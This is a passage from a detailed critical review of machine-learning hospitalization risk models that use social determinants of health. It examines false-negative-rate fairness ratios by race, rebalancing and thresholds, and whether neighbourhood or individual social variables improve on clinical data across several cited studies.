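The team also ran a causal search on 18 of the top features. This kind of algorithm starts by linking all the variables to each other. It removes the link between any two variables that are unrelated among patients with the same values of some of the others, then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. The resulting graph had a direct link from an area's rate of aggravated assault to hospitalization. In the graph, the assault rate was also a common cause of housing stability and hospitalization, which were unrelated once the assault rate was held fixed.

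The team calls housing instability a key factor that interventions could change, but if their graph is right, finding a patient a stable home would not change the patient's risk of a hospital stay. The graph is easier to doubt than the advice. If the assault rate is a county figure, it may partly indicate whether a patient used the hospital in Gainesville or the one in Jacksonville, and two hospitals can differ in how readily they admit people.

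The team came closest to testing the score against clinical information when it put the score into a regression with patients' demographic and clinical characteristics, such as age, sex and other illnesses. Each one-decile increase in the score multiplied the odds of a hospital stay by 1.22 (interval 1.15 to 1.29), which makes the odds about six times as high in the top decile as in the bottom one. The September version had a smaller multiplier, 1.16. The score therefore contains some information that those characteristics don't. The team also attributes 33.8% of the increased risk to unmet social needs and other factors outside the clinical profile (40.3% in the September version). That claim is too strong because the score includes smoking and an insurance type tied to age, and the regression can't separate the effect of a social problem from the effect of whatever came with it.

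### Missed patients by race

The two preprints give the same false negative rate (FNR) ratios for each set of variables. The team considers ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 fair.

| FNR ratio | Model | Individual-level | Contextual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to White | XGBoost | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Black to White | Ridge regression | 1.18 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Hispanic to White | XGBoost | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.22 |
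| Hispanic to White | Ridge regression | 1.73 | 2.12 | 1.32 |

Contextual variables on their own gave the worst ratio in every row. Adding them to the individual-level variables raised three of the four ratios. In the ridge model, the Black-to-White ratio rose from 1.18, inside the band, to 1.44, well outside it. The Hispanic-to-White ratio improved from 1.73 to 1.32 but stayed outside. XGBoost with both sets of variables was inside the band for both groups, and XGBoost with only individual-level variables was even closer to equality, at 0.98 and 1.00. On these numbers, XGBoost without neighbourhood data would have been the simplest good choice, though its AUROC would have been 0.01 to 0.02 lower.

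Huang and colleagues interpret the results a little differently in the September preprint. They suggest that the contextual variables may have caused the ridge model's bias, and that using both kinds of variable may have reduced it, though the model was still skewed toward White patients, meaning that its errors fell less heavily on them, the largest group in the data, than on smaller groups. Whether using both kinds reduced the bias depends on which model is used for comparison. The full ridge model was much better than the contextual model for Hispanic patients and no different for Black patients. It was worse for Black patients than the individual-level model, which is the one a clinic would more likely have. Huang and colleagues are right that the ridge model was still skewed, whichever comparison is used, and that skew is why they went on to try bias corrections on it.

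The preprints don't explain why the neighbourhood data hurt. Black patients in the cohort lived in areas with more murders and car thefts, and in the September analysis stable housing in an area with more theft and assault went with a higher predicted risk. The data might therefore have been expected to raise Black patients' predicted risk, so that fewer of them were missed. Perhaps a single weight per variable, fitted to a cohort that is half White, described the link between place and illness less well for Black patients. XGBoost's better ratios fit that idea, but the team did not test it.

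A ratio also can't show which group gained or lost. Suppose the ridge model with individual-level variables missed 40% of White patients and 47% of Black patients, for a ratio of 1.18. If adding the contextual variables cut the White rate to 33% and left the Black rate at 47%, the ratio would be 1.44 (allowing for rounding). Black patients would be no worse off, and the model would be better overall. If the White rate instead stayed at 40%, the same ratio would mean the Black rate had risen to 58%, and the new variables would have harmed Black patients. The two rates would show which of these happened, but the team's table has only the ratios.

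### How far to trust the ratios

The table has no confidence intervals, and the uncertainty must be large, especially for Hispanic patients. Suppose the test set held a fifth of the cohort, one in eight patients in each group was hospitalized, and the full ridge model missed 40% of the hospitalized White patients. The test set would include about 128 hospitalized White patients, 100 Black and 12 Hispanic. By the standard formula, the 95% interval would be roughly 1.1 to 1.9 for the Black-to-White ratio of 1.44 and 0.7 to 2.3 for the Hispanic-to-White ratio of 1.32. The apparent improvement in that ratio from 1.73 to 1.32 would amount to a difference of two patients.

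The group sizes in this calculation are guesses, but a real example gives similar results. *Fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a software package that puts intervals around fairness ratios and applies it to a model that predicts death within 28 days for patients with respiratory failure. The test set had 1,076 patients, of whom roughly 160 died. The model missed 38% of the women who died and 62% of the men, a ratio of 0.61, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.86. The upper limit was nearly double the lower one, even though both groups were large and their miss rates were far apart.

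Recent surveys cited in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) conclude that researchers who ignore this uncertainty both mistake chance for bias and overlook real gaps. The package's method recalculates the ratio on many random redraws of the test patients. It becomes unreliable when a group is extremely small, so it might not have worked for the Hispanic comparison, though it would have worked for the Black-to-White one.

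All the patients also came from a single health system, and the individual-level variables depend on how its staff write notes and how its software extracts data from them. When Wang and colleagues checked that software against a survey, it missed every patient who reported unstable housing. Except on physical activity, it agreed with the survey about as often for Black patients as for others, which makes it a less likely source of the gap between Black and White patients. However, the check included only 94 Black patients, and too few Hispanic patients to draw any conclusions about them.

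The study's biggest omission is a comparison with a risk model built from clinical features alone. The team had diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values for these patients but did not report such a model. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the social variables caused the ratio of 1.44 or whether a conventional model would have missed Black patients just as often. The study compares one set of social variables with another, so it does not show whether a hospital should add social variables to the model it already has.

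### A second cohort, without diabetes

Three years later, much of the same group tried the score on patients in general. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (Gou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 17,857 adults who had answered routine questions about their social circumstances at UF Health primary care clinics between 2018 and mid-2022. Their average age was 46, younger than the diabetes patients, and 70% were women. About 63% were White, 23% Black and 8% Hispanic. Only 747 (4.2%) were hospitalized within a year.

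This time the team had only 13 patient-level features and no contextual variables. They describe these features as social determinants, but the list includes age, sex and race or ethnicity. Four others (insurance, smoking, alcohol and drug use) each had the same recorded value for at least 99% of patients, so they could contribute almost nothing.

Gou and colleagues started with the model already fitted to the diabetes patients and refitted it with increasing amounts of the new data, from none to 70% of the cohort. They tested every version on the same remaining 5,355 patients. With no refitting, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.41 and logistic regression about 0.45. Both are worse than chance (0.5), which means the original score tended to rate patients who had the outcome as lower risk than those who did not.

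The team attributes this to differences between the two cohorts, which differed in many ways. In the diabetes study, software extracted housing status from patients' notes, and 0.8% of patients had a record of homelessness. In the new study, most of the variables came from questions to patients, and the figure was 10.9%. "Unknown" meant that nobody had written anything about housing in the first cohort, but probably that the patient had skipped a question in the second. A model that had learned to associate "unknown" with lower risk could easily make wrong predictions in the second cohort.

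Refitting on a tenth of the new data raised the AUROC substantially, and refitting on 70% brought it to 0.671 for XGBoost and 0.657 for logistic regression. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 15.1% were hospitalized, compared with 0.9% of those in the lowest decile. Age influenced the predictions more than any other feature, as expected in a group of adults of all ages, so a comparison with a model using only age and sex would have helped show how much the social variables added. The team also repeated the causal search, and the new graph linked hospitalization directly to age, race and employment, but not to food insecurity or financial constraints, although both ranked among the most influential features for prediction.

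Gou and colleagues conclude that the score generalizes effectively beyond diabetes, but their results show only that the method does. A model of the same type fitted to 12,502 new patients was moderately accurate, while the original fitted score failed completely. Any hospital that wants to use the score would need its own data and a new round of checks.

### An FNR ratio of 1.00

The team compared three ways of preparing the training data: leaving it unchanged, dropping patients without a hospital stay until the two groups were the same size (undersampling), and repeating patients with a hospital stay until the groups were the same size (oversampling). The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.671, 0.669 and 0.665 respectively, but the false negative rates changed greatly.

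| Training data | FNR, Black | FNR, White | FNR, Hispanic | Black-to-White ratio | Hispanic-to-White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Undersampled | 0.375 | 0.388 | 0.536 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Oversampled | 0.581 | 0.531 | 0.771 | 1.10 | 1.46 |

Gou and colleagues say the version in the first row had the best AUROC and the most balanced errors. They take this as evidence that a score can be both moderately accurate and equitable between groups.

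But a model with an FNR of 0.998 finds only 2 in 1,000 of the patients who will be hospitalized. The test set had about 220 such patients, so it would find fewer than one. When a model misses nearly everyone, the ratio of FNRs between any two groups is close to 1. This also happened with age. With undersampled data, the model missed patients under 65 about twice as often as older patients (a ratio of 2.08). Without undersampling, the ratio was 1.003 because the model missed nearly all patients in both age groups.

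The likely cause is the threshold. Gou and colleagues don't state one in their table of error rates, but a default of 50% would produce this pattern. Even among the 1% of patients with the highest scores only 15% went into hospital, so a model with accurate predictions would hardly ever give anyone a risk above 50%. Rebalancing moves the predictions and leaves the threshold where it was. The sample sizes imply 525 patients with a hospital stay and 11,977 without one in the training data. Making the two sides equal has this effect on a patient's odds, the probability of a stay divided by the probability of none:

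odds after rebalancing = odds before × (11,977 / 525) ≈ odds before × 23

After rebalancing, a patient with a true risk of 4.2%, the cohort average, gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets 72%. A 50% threshold on the rebalanced model is therefore about the same as a 4.2% threshold on the original, so it flags everyone with above-average risk.

Lowering the threshold directly would have been simpler. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) refitted risk models for ten clinical datasets, totalling 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing. No rebalancing method improved the AUROC, which fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. They note that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often give the same gain in sensitivity.

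Gou and colleagues' error rates have other problems. A group's FNR can round to 0.998 only if the group has at least 400 hospitalized patients for each one the model finds. Black and White patients both having that rate would require at least 800 hospitalized patients, but the whole cohort had 747. The figures therefore can't be plain shares of patients, and may be averages over several runs. The 0.998 also conflicts with the team's threshold search on the same version of the model. At their preferred threshold of 0.69, the model flagged 671 of the 5,355 test patients and found 32% of those who were hospitalized. At 0.36 it flagged 3,559 people, about 200 of whom were hospitalized. If the scores were real probabilities, more than 1,280 should have been.

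The other two rows are more informative. With undersampled data, the model found 62% of the Black patients who were hospitalized and 61% of the White patients, which is fair to those two groups in any ordinary sense. It found only 46% of the Hispanic patients. With oversampled data, it found 47% of White patients and 23% of Hispanic patients. Both Hispanic-to-White ratios are outside the band, as they were for ridge regression in the diabetes cohort. But the numbers are again small. The test set had around 414 Hispanic patients, so if 4.2% of them were hospitalized, that is 17 people. An FNR of 0.536 would then mean the model missed about 9 of the 17, with an interval of roughly 31% to 74%, which includes the White FNR of 39%.

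*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) compares levelling down with levelling up, in which a developer raises the worse-off group's rate without lowering the other group's. One way to require levelling up is to set a minimum rate for every group, because a developer cannot meet a minimum for one group by lowering another group's rate. This usually reduces overall accuracy somewhat. If a clinic required a model to find at least 40% of the hospitalized patients in each group, the version with the perfect ratio would fail, the oversampled version would fail for Hispanic patients, and the undersampled version would pass.

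## Adding social variables to models that already use clinical data

The Florida diabetes score was not compared with a clinical model. Most hospitals that consider social variables already run a model on diagnoses, laboratory results and past visits, so they need to know whether the new variables improve that model, and for which patients. Several teams have tested this by fitting a model twice, once with clinical data alone and once with social variables added. Their results are mixed, as *Comparison of predicting cardiovascular disease hospitalization*, a study from New York City, also concluded. Neighbourhood data have rarely improved accuracy for patients as a whole, but two studies of heart failure reported gains for Black patients or for underserved patients more broadly.

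### Neighbourhood data and the average patient

The largest early test with detailed results was *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes* (Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues, 2018), set in Durham County, North Carolina. It used records from Duke University's health system and a community clinic for underserved patients. The researchers fitted their models to 90,097 adults who had used these services in the year before January 2009, and tested them on 122,812 adults selected in the same way three years later. The clinical model had 41 features, covering demographics (including race and insurance), illnesses, drugs, laboratory tests and past visits. The social variable was a single score for the patient's census tract, combining measures such as crowding, home values, unemployment, poverty and education.

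The team used a random survival forest, a method that averages many decision trees to estimate how soon each patient will have an event. They measured accuracy with the C statistic, the equivalent of the AUROC for this kind of model.

| Outcome within three years | Tract score alone | Clinical data alone | Gain from adding the tract score to the clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident admission | 0.606 | 0.747 | +0.008 |
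| Emergency department visit | 0.629 | 0.746 | +0.006 |
| Asthma admission | 0.608 | 0.752 | +0.004 |
| Outpatient visit | 0.507 | 0.674 | +0.003 |
| Influenza admission | 0.503 | 0.562 | +0.003 |
| Inpatient visit | 0.532 | 0.740 | +0.002 |
| Stroke | 0.500 | 0.854 | +0.001 |
| Heart attack | 0.525 | 0.892 | 0.000 |

The biggest gain was 0.008, and Bhavsar and colleagues concluded that the score did not improve prediction for any outcome. They found similar results with a much wider set of census variables and with time horizons from 30 days to three years. Neighbourhood was still clearly related to health, as patients in poorer tracts had every kind of event sooner except outpatient visits.

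The likely reason is that the clinical records already contained much of what the tract score could add. In the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods, 75% of patients were Black and patients averaged 0.97 emergency visits in the previous year, compared with 21% and 0.16 in the richest quarter. A model that uses race and past visits therefore already has some information about the neighbourhood. The clinical data explained 31% of the variation in the tract score, and age, sex, race and insurance alone explained 29%. Overlap can't be the full explanation, because about 69% of the variation remained unexplained, and that part evidently had little to do with who would need care.

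Bhavsar and colleagues did not report accuracy by race, although 37,774 of the patients in their training data were Black. (Their table swaps the totals for White and "Other" patients. The quarterly figures show that 42,950 were White.) The study is good evidence that tract data don't improve predictions for the average patient in Durham, but it doesn't show whether they do for Black patients.

A much larger study had the same result. Schuler, O'Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status*, used data from 2,951,588 adults at Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, to predict health care use and death over one year. Adding neighbourhood socioeconomic status did not improve the models under any modelling strategy they tried. They limit this conclusion to short-term prediction in insured populations, which is sensible because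 uninsured people may have the least complete records.

Social variables can still improve predictions for some groups when average accuracy doesn't change. Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators*, predicted the yearly health costs of about 1.18 million privately insured Americans. They added measures of each member's ZIP code, such as income, unemployment and racial makeup. A boosted decision tree model explained 38.8% of the variation in cost without these measures and 38.7% with them. But among people in areas with high poverty, high inequality or many uninsured residents, the measures reduced the underestimate of cost by about 3%, or $200 per person per year. Because the study defined these groups by area instead of race and predicted cost instead of illness, its result is only indirect evidence about racial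 fairness.

### Intensive care in Boston

Yang and colleagues tested the value of adding county data to models for sicker patients. Their main cohort was 42,665 adults who were in intensive care at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC-IV records and had spent at least three days in hospital. They predicted death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, and death within a year. The clinical data were structured records (such as laboratory results, other illnesses and severity scores), the text of discharge notes, or both. They added data from one of their three county-level sources to each of these, and fitted logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models.

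County data alone predicted all three outcomes poorly, with AUROCs below 0.60, and adding them to the clinical data did not detectably change the AUROC. The team then repeated the readmission test on 13,324 patients in All of Us, a national research programme that draws on more than 35 hospitals, because Boston patients might live in places too similar to each other for area data to help. The AUROC was 0.60 with and without seven social measures. This test was also limited, because the measures described areas that share the first three digits of a ZIP code, which are often very large.

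Some other measures did change. One was the expected calibration error, which sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between prediction and reality:

ECE = Σ (share of patients in the bin) × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|

For death in hospital, adding County Health Rankings data to the full clinical record reduced this error from 0.11 to 0.03 and the FPR from 0.09 to 0.04. But recall (sensitivity) fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the model missed 53% of the patients who died, up from 39%.

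Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. The model without county data flags 61 of them, along with 81 of the 900 who survive. With county data, it flags 47 of those who die and 36 survivors, so the hospital avoids 45 false alarms but misses 14 more deaths. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more death. At the 20% threshold used earlier for net benefit, four false alarms offset one correctly flagged death. Net benefit is then about 41 per 1,000 patients without county data and 38 with it, so the model with county data is slightly worse by this measure, although it is better calibrated.

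The county data may not have caused the change. Yang and colleagues ran a separate random search for model settings for each set of features, and different settings can shift all the predicted risks up or down without much changing the order of the patients. They used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a downward shift would reduce both false alarms and recall, and would improve calibration if the risks had been too high. The AUROC hardly moved (0.90 to 0.89), which fits this explanation. A hospital could probably have got similar error rates from the original model by raising its threshold.

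### The Black diabetic patients in the Boston data

Yang and colleagues suggest that county data can help specific groups. They fitted separate models to five groups of diabetic patients, including 1,710 Black patients. In their summary table, county data significantly improved calibration error, false positive rate or recall for the Black patients in seven cases and significantly worsened them in seven.

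The table has room for 81 comparisons (three measures, three outcomes, three kinds of clinical data and three county sources). The detailed results cover only the best-performing county source in each case, however, so the team probably ran 27. With a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 27 tests, or four in 81. Fourteen is clearly more than that, so adding the county data did go along with real changes in the models. But the changes did not favour the patients. The false positive rate changed significantly in six of the nine pairs of models:

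| Clinical data | Outcome | FPR without → with county data | Recall without → with county data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records | Readmission | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.31 → 0.56 |
| Structured records | Death within a year | 0.27 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.41 |
| Notes | Death in hospital | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.19 → 0.07 |
| Notes | Readmission | 0.01 → 0.17 | 0.02 → 0.20 |
| Both | Readmission | 0.17 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.14 |
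| Both | Death within a year | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.52 → 0.66 |

In every row, the FPR and recall moved in the same direction. Three of the models flagged more patients after the addition and three flagged fewer, while the AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 in any of the six. This is what one would expect if the models' predicted risks were drifting up and down around a fixed threshold. (The count itself may be slightly off. The summary table lists one calibration result as worse where the detailed figures show the error falling from 0.30 to 0.26, which would make the tally eight to six.)

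The test set was also small, with about 510 of the 1,710 patients. At the 6% readmission rate of the whole Boston cohort, they would have had 30 to 40 readmissions, so identifying one more readmitted patient would raise recall by about 3 points. Results in the summary table were better for diabetic patients over 75, with five improvements and one deterioration, but that group is defined by age, not race. The Boston data give no reason to expect county variables to either help or harm Black patients.

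The team also compared false positive rates by race in the full cohort, but no other error rates. Older, Black and female patients had higher false positive rates in the readmission model. These results don't show which patients the model missed.

### Heart failure: gains for Black patients

The best-known positive result comes from the American Heart Association's heart failure registry, Get With The Guidelines. Matthew Segar, Ambarish Pandey and colleagues used its data to predict death in hospital, and The Hospitalist described their study, published in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2022. Pandey objected that older scores give Black patients a lower risk than otherwise identical patients who are not Black, which could keep them from getting treatment.

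Researchers fitted random forests to data from 123,634 patients admitted between 2010 and 2020, of whom 23,453 were Black. They fitted some models separately to Black and non-Black patients, and about nine in ten of the non-Black patients were White. In a test set of 82,420 patients, the C statistic was 0.81 for Black patients and 0.82 for non-Black patients. The registry's older score had a C statistic of 0.69 for both groups. Most of that improvement did not come from social variables, since the new models also differed in their method and clinical features.

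The test of social variables was a narrower one. The team added data on the patient's ZIP code, such as household income, unemployment, poverty and the share of adults without a high-school degree, to a model that already had the clinical features. Prediction improved for Black patients and did not improve for non-Black patients. The team's main figure for Black patients was a net reclassification improvement of 0.22, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.30. This measure counts how many predictions move in the right direction:

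NRI = [P(up | died) − P(down | died)] + [P(down | survived) − P(up | survived)]

Here "up" means that the new model gives the patient a higher risk or risk category than the old one. The NRI runs from −2 to 2, so 0.22 does not mean that 22% of patients got a better prediction. If 50% of the patients who died moved up and 40% moved down, and 52% of the survivors moved down and 40% moved up, the NRI would be 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. The NRI also ignores the size of a move, except that a move must cross a boundary when risk categories are used, so many small changes can produce a respectable NRI. It doesn't give the number of additional dying patients the new model flags at a hospital's own threshold, which the hospital would want to know.

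Still, the team's decision curves, which show a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, also favoured the social variables for Black patients. The variables mattered more in the models for Black patients too, where five were among the 20 strongest predictors and together accounted for 11.6% of what the team calls population-attributable risk. This is the estimated share of deaths that would not happen if the risk factors were absent, and it is valid only if the factors cause the deaths. For non-Black patients, the only social variable in the top 20 was the share of residents over 65, which accounted for 0.5%. An editor's note in the same journal went further and claimed that models like these make race unnecessary in risk prediction, which is a separate question.

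HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias* covers a Northwestern University study that also reported gains that year. The study included 210,368 heart failure patients, and the team fitted five kinds of model to predict whether a patient would either have a long hospital stay or die in hospital. The best, a random forest, had only modest accuracy and selectively underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status, too often rating them low-risk when they went on to have the outcome. Adding 15 social measures based on where patients lived, including the Area Deprivation Index, made the models significantly fairer without reducing accuracy.

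This finding is the most directly relevant because it concerns missed patients and comes from a large dataset. But the Northwestern team used the same Get With The Guidelines registry as Segar and Pandey, so many patients were probably in both studies, and the two results are only partly independent. The outcome also combines death with a longer hospital stay, which depends partly on a patient's circumstances. A patient with no safe home to go to can stay in hospital for extra days, and a model with neighbourhood data might predict those days well without predicting deaths any better.

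Results for Black patients are less encouraging in *Social Determinants of Health Data Improve the Prediction of Cardiac Outcomes*, which covers women with breast cancer, a group at risk of heart damage. A model fitted to 765 Black patients had a C statistic of 0.74 without social data and 0.75 with them, while a model for 3,321 White patients stayed at 0.79. The paper describes the gain for Black patients as significant, but it is only 0.01, and the intervals (0.72 to 0.76 and 0.73 to 0.78) largely overlap. The gain is in the same direction as the registry study's but adds little to that evidence.

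*Predicting incident cardiovascular disease among African-American adults* used data from the Jackson Heart Study, a long-running study of African-American adults, to predict heart disease and stroke over ten years with three kinds of model. Adding social variables did not improve overall accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to. Even so, eight of the 15 strongest predictors were social, including insurance, experiences of discrimination and nearby food stores. A variable can rank high because it replaces others that carry the same information, without making the model more accurate. This is a good reason not to read much into lists of top predictors, including the one from the registry study.

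### The Medicare survey

*Social Determinants of Health Improve Predictive Accuracy of Clinical Risk Models* (2020) reports the largest corrections for minority patients but has the smallest sample. It linked data on 3,614 people from the 2016 and 2017 Medicare Current Beneficiary Survey to their insurance claims. About 11%, roughly 400 people, were Black or Hispanic, and the study analyzed these two groups as one.

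The team compared four models. The first used age and sex, the second added illnesses, the third also added social variables, and the fourth used social variables alone. The team judged each model by its observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that occurred in a group divided by the number the model predicted. Among White people, the ratios were similar under all four models. Among Black and Hispanic people, the model with age, sex and illnesses had ratios of 1.20 for hospital stays, 1.70 for cardiovascular stays and 0.79 for deaths, so it predicted too few stays and too many deaths. Adding the social variables brought the ratio close to 1 for every outcome.

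A model with a ratio of 1.70 predicts only 59% of the cardiovascular stays that happen, which would keep many people below any threshold. The social variables apparently removed this serious error. But the ratio is imprecise. If 6% of the 400 people had a cardiovascular stay, it is based on 24 people, and its interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.5.

A ratio of 1 also doesn't show that a model can distinguish between individuals. A model that gave all 400 people a 6% risk would have a perfect ratio but couldn't tell them apart. The study therefore shows better calibration for the group as a whole, but the false negative rate remains unknown.

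It also confirms a problem with using cost as a stand-in for need. After adjustment, Black and Hispanic people had cardiovascular stays at 1.78 times the rate of White people, but their yearly costs were almost the same.

### Individual-level variables from notes and questionnaires

The studies so far mostly used facts about places. Two recent ones used facts about patients, taken from clinicians' notes.

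Hobensack, Davoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the influence of social risk factors on machine learning model performance*, used records from one US home health care agency to predict hospital admissions and emergency department visits. They tested four models, each with and without the social factors mentioned in notes, and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. LightGBM, which is similar to XGBoost, performed best. The social factors had only a modest effect. One might have expected a larger one, since nurses who visit patients at home can see their housing and food and have a reason to write about them.

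The most recent comparison also comes from the University of Florida, from some of the researchers behind the diabetes score. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, followed 6,207 patients for six months after a hospital admission for heart failure and predicted death or another heart failure admission. They modelled two forms of the disease separately. In heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat, and in the reduced form it pumps out too little. The team started with clinical features, added individual-level variables from notes, and then added 968 county-level variables. These are the C statistics for logistic regression:

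| | Clinical only | Plus individual-level | Plus individual-level and county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved (1,417 patients) | 0.586 | 0.581 | 0.603 |
| Reduced (4,790 patients) | 0.637 | 0.649 | 0.641 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that county variables were particularly helpful in the preserved form and individual variables in the reduced form. But the differences in the table could all be noise. Individual variables raised the C statistic in the reduced form and lowered it in the preserved form, while county variables did the opposite. The test set for the preserved form had about 283 patients. If a quarter of them had the outcome, the confidence interval around a C statistic of 0.60 would run from about 0.52 to 0.68. Comparing two models on the same patients is less uncertain than that, but a gain of 0.017 would still need a formal test. The team didn't run one, which they list as a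 limitation, and they call the gains small.

The reported FNR ratio of Black to White patients was 0.78 in the preserved form, so the model missed Black patients less often than White patients. The ratio of Hispanic to White patients was 1.22 in the reduced form. The paper describes both ratios as within the usual band of 0.80 to 1.25, though 0.78 is just outside it. The ratio for Hispanic patients may be based on very few people, because their published 26% share of the cohort looks like a mistake. The shares for all racial and ethnic groups add up to 126%, and the same health system's other cohorts were 4% to 8% Hispanic. Neither ratio can show how the social variables changed the gap without the same ratio for the clinical-only model.

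Asking patients directly may work better. *Patient-Reported Social and Behavioral Determinants of Health and Estimated Risk of Hospitalization* describes a survey of 4,685 US veterans whose predicted risk of hospitalization or death was in the top quarter. A logistic regression that included their answers predicted hospitalization better than one that used only their records. The respondents chose to take part, and the result is for all of them together, not broken down by race.

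### Why the studies disagree

The usual explanation for the mixed results is whether the social variables describe areas or individuals. According to Yang and colleagues, most earlier studies with area data found no improvement, while those with individual data generally did, often for one outcome, such as suicide attempts, in one kind of patient. This makes sense because an area average can be wrong for everyone who lives there. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health* (Xia, An and colleagues, 2024) adds some support from four US cohorts with 26,316 participants. Low income, low education and unemployment were associated with more heart disease at both the individual and area levels, but adding only area variables to a standard risk equation did not improve how well it ranked people by risk.

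But whether the social variables describe individuals or areas can't explain the gains for Black patients. The two heart failure registry studies, which are the main evidence that social variables help, both used area data, while the Jackson study used individual-level variables and found no improvement. The number and size of the areas may matter more. The Boston cohort included only patients from Massachusetts, which has 14 counties, so in any one year the county data could sort patients into at most 14 groups, regardless of the number of variables. The registry covers hospitals around the country and its studies used ZIP codes, which gave the models far more places to compare.

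The strength of the clinical baseline explains some of the remaining differences between studies. The Medicare study had the weakest baseline, with age, sex and illnesses but no laboratory results or vital signs, and it had the largest correction. The model of intensive care deaths had an AUROC of 0.90 without a county variable, which left little room for improvement. But a weak baseline doesn't guarantee a gain. In Durham, the influenza model had a C statistic of only 0.562, and adding the tract score raised it by 0.003.

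The outcome seems a better guide there. Predictions in Durham improved most for accidents, emergency visits and asthma, the only three outcomes that the tract score could predict on its own. A neighbourhood could plausibly affect all three. Predictions of heart attacks and strokes barely improved. The outcome can't explain why the registry study's result differed from Boston's, however, since both studies predicted death in hospital and the Boston team found no gain. Heart failure patients and intensive care patients differ, but it would be surprising if that alone reversed the result.

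The choice of metric is probably the main reason the studies disagree. The large studies that found no benefit measured accuracy over all patients at once, while those that found one looked at groups. A gain in a minority group barely changes the overall AUROC. Suppose a fifth of the patients are Black and all groups have the same event rate. Then only 4% of the pairs that the AUROC compares consist of two Black patients. If social variables raised the AUROC among Black patients from 0.74 to 0.79 and changed nothing else, the overall AUROC would rise by 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.002. Bhavsar and colleagues found changes of about that size in Durham and reasonably treated them as negligible.

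So the negative studies and the registry studies may both be right. The Durham team could test this without collecting new data. Their cohort had more Black patients than the registry study's training data, and they would only need to calculate the C statistics and false negative rates separately by race.

The reliability of these results depends heavily on group size. The registry study used data from 23,453 Black patients, and its interval was well away from zero. The Boston models were trained on about 1,200 Black diabetic patients, with up to 1,327 county variables that the team had to compress first. Chance can easily push results from groups that small in either direction, and the Boston results were mixed.

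The table sets out the main comparisons. "Better" refers only to the measure named in the same row.

| Study | Patients | Social variables | Outcome | After adding social variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhavsar and colleagues | 90,097 adults in Durham County | Census tract score | Eight, from emergency visits to stroke | C statistic up by 0.000 to 0.008; no results by race |
| Yang and colleagues | 42,665 intensive care patients | County | Death, readmission | AUROC unchanged; for Black diabetic patients, 7 measures better and 7 worse |
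| Get With The Guidelines registry study | 123,634 heart failure patients | ZIP code | Death in hospital | Better reclassification for Black patients (0.22); no gain for others |
| Northwestern study, same registry | 210,368 heart failure patients | 15 area measures | Long stay or death in hospital | Fairer for underserved groups; accuracy unchanged |
| *Social Determinants of Health Improve Predictive Accuracy of Clinical Risk Models* | 3,614 people on Medicare | Survey | Hospital stays, death | Observed-to-expected ratio for Black and Hispanic people near 1, from as high as 1.70 |
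| Hobensack and colleagues | Patients of one home care agency | Clinicians' notes | Hospital and emergency visits | Modest effect |
| Yeh and colleagues | 6,207 heart failure patients | Notes and county | Readmission or death | C statistic up by 0.017 and 0.004, untested |

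## Why a gap can remain after social variables are added

Several of these models still missed cases more often in some groups than in others after social variables were added. The Florida ridge model, for example, had a Black-to-White FNR ratio of 1.44 with every social variable included. A gap like this can have at least four causes. The records may describe social conditions less accurately for one group than for another. The variables may describe patients' areas rather than the patients themselves. A single model fitted to all patients may suit the largest group best. The outcome may measure how much care patients received as well as how ill they were.

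Better social data could largely fix poor records and the use of area-level variables when the cause is personal. It helps a badly fitting model only in special cases, and it can't fix an outcome that measures the wrong thing.

### Uneven records

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 White patients and 200 of 1,000 Black patients have unstable housing, which raises their yearly risk of a hospital stay from 10% to 30%. Each group has 140 stays, and the hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. A model with no housing variable predicts a 14% risk for everyone and flags nobody. It misses every hospitalized patient in both groups, so the ratio of their false negative rates (FNR) is 1.

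For example, a model might add a housing variable that is recorded for 90% of White patients with unstable housing but only 50% of Black patients with unstable housing. The model would treat everyone without a record as stably housed.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with unstable housing | 200 | 200 |
| Unstable housing on record, so flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Hospital stays | 140 | 140 |
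| Stays among flagged patients | 54 | 30 |
| FNR | 61% | 79% |

The FNR ratio is now 1.28, just outside the usual band, but the model finds 54 White and 30 Black patients it would have missed before. Both groups are better off, even though a gap has opened between them.

Statisticians describe this kind of problem with a variable's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects the truth. If z is a patient's true circumstances and u is random recording error, the record contains x = z + u, and

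reliability = Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

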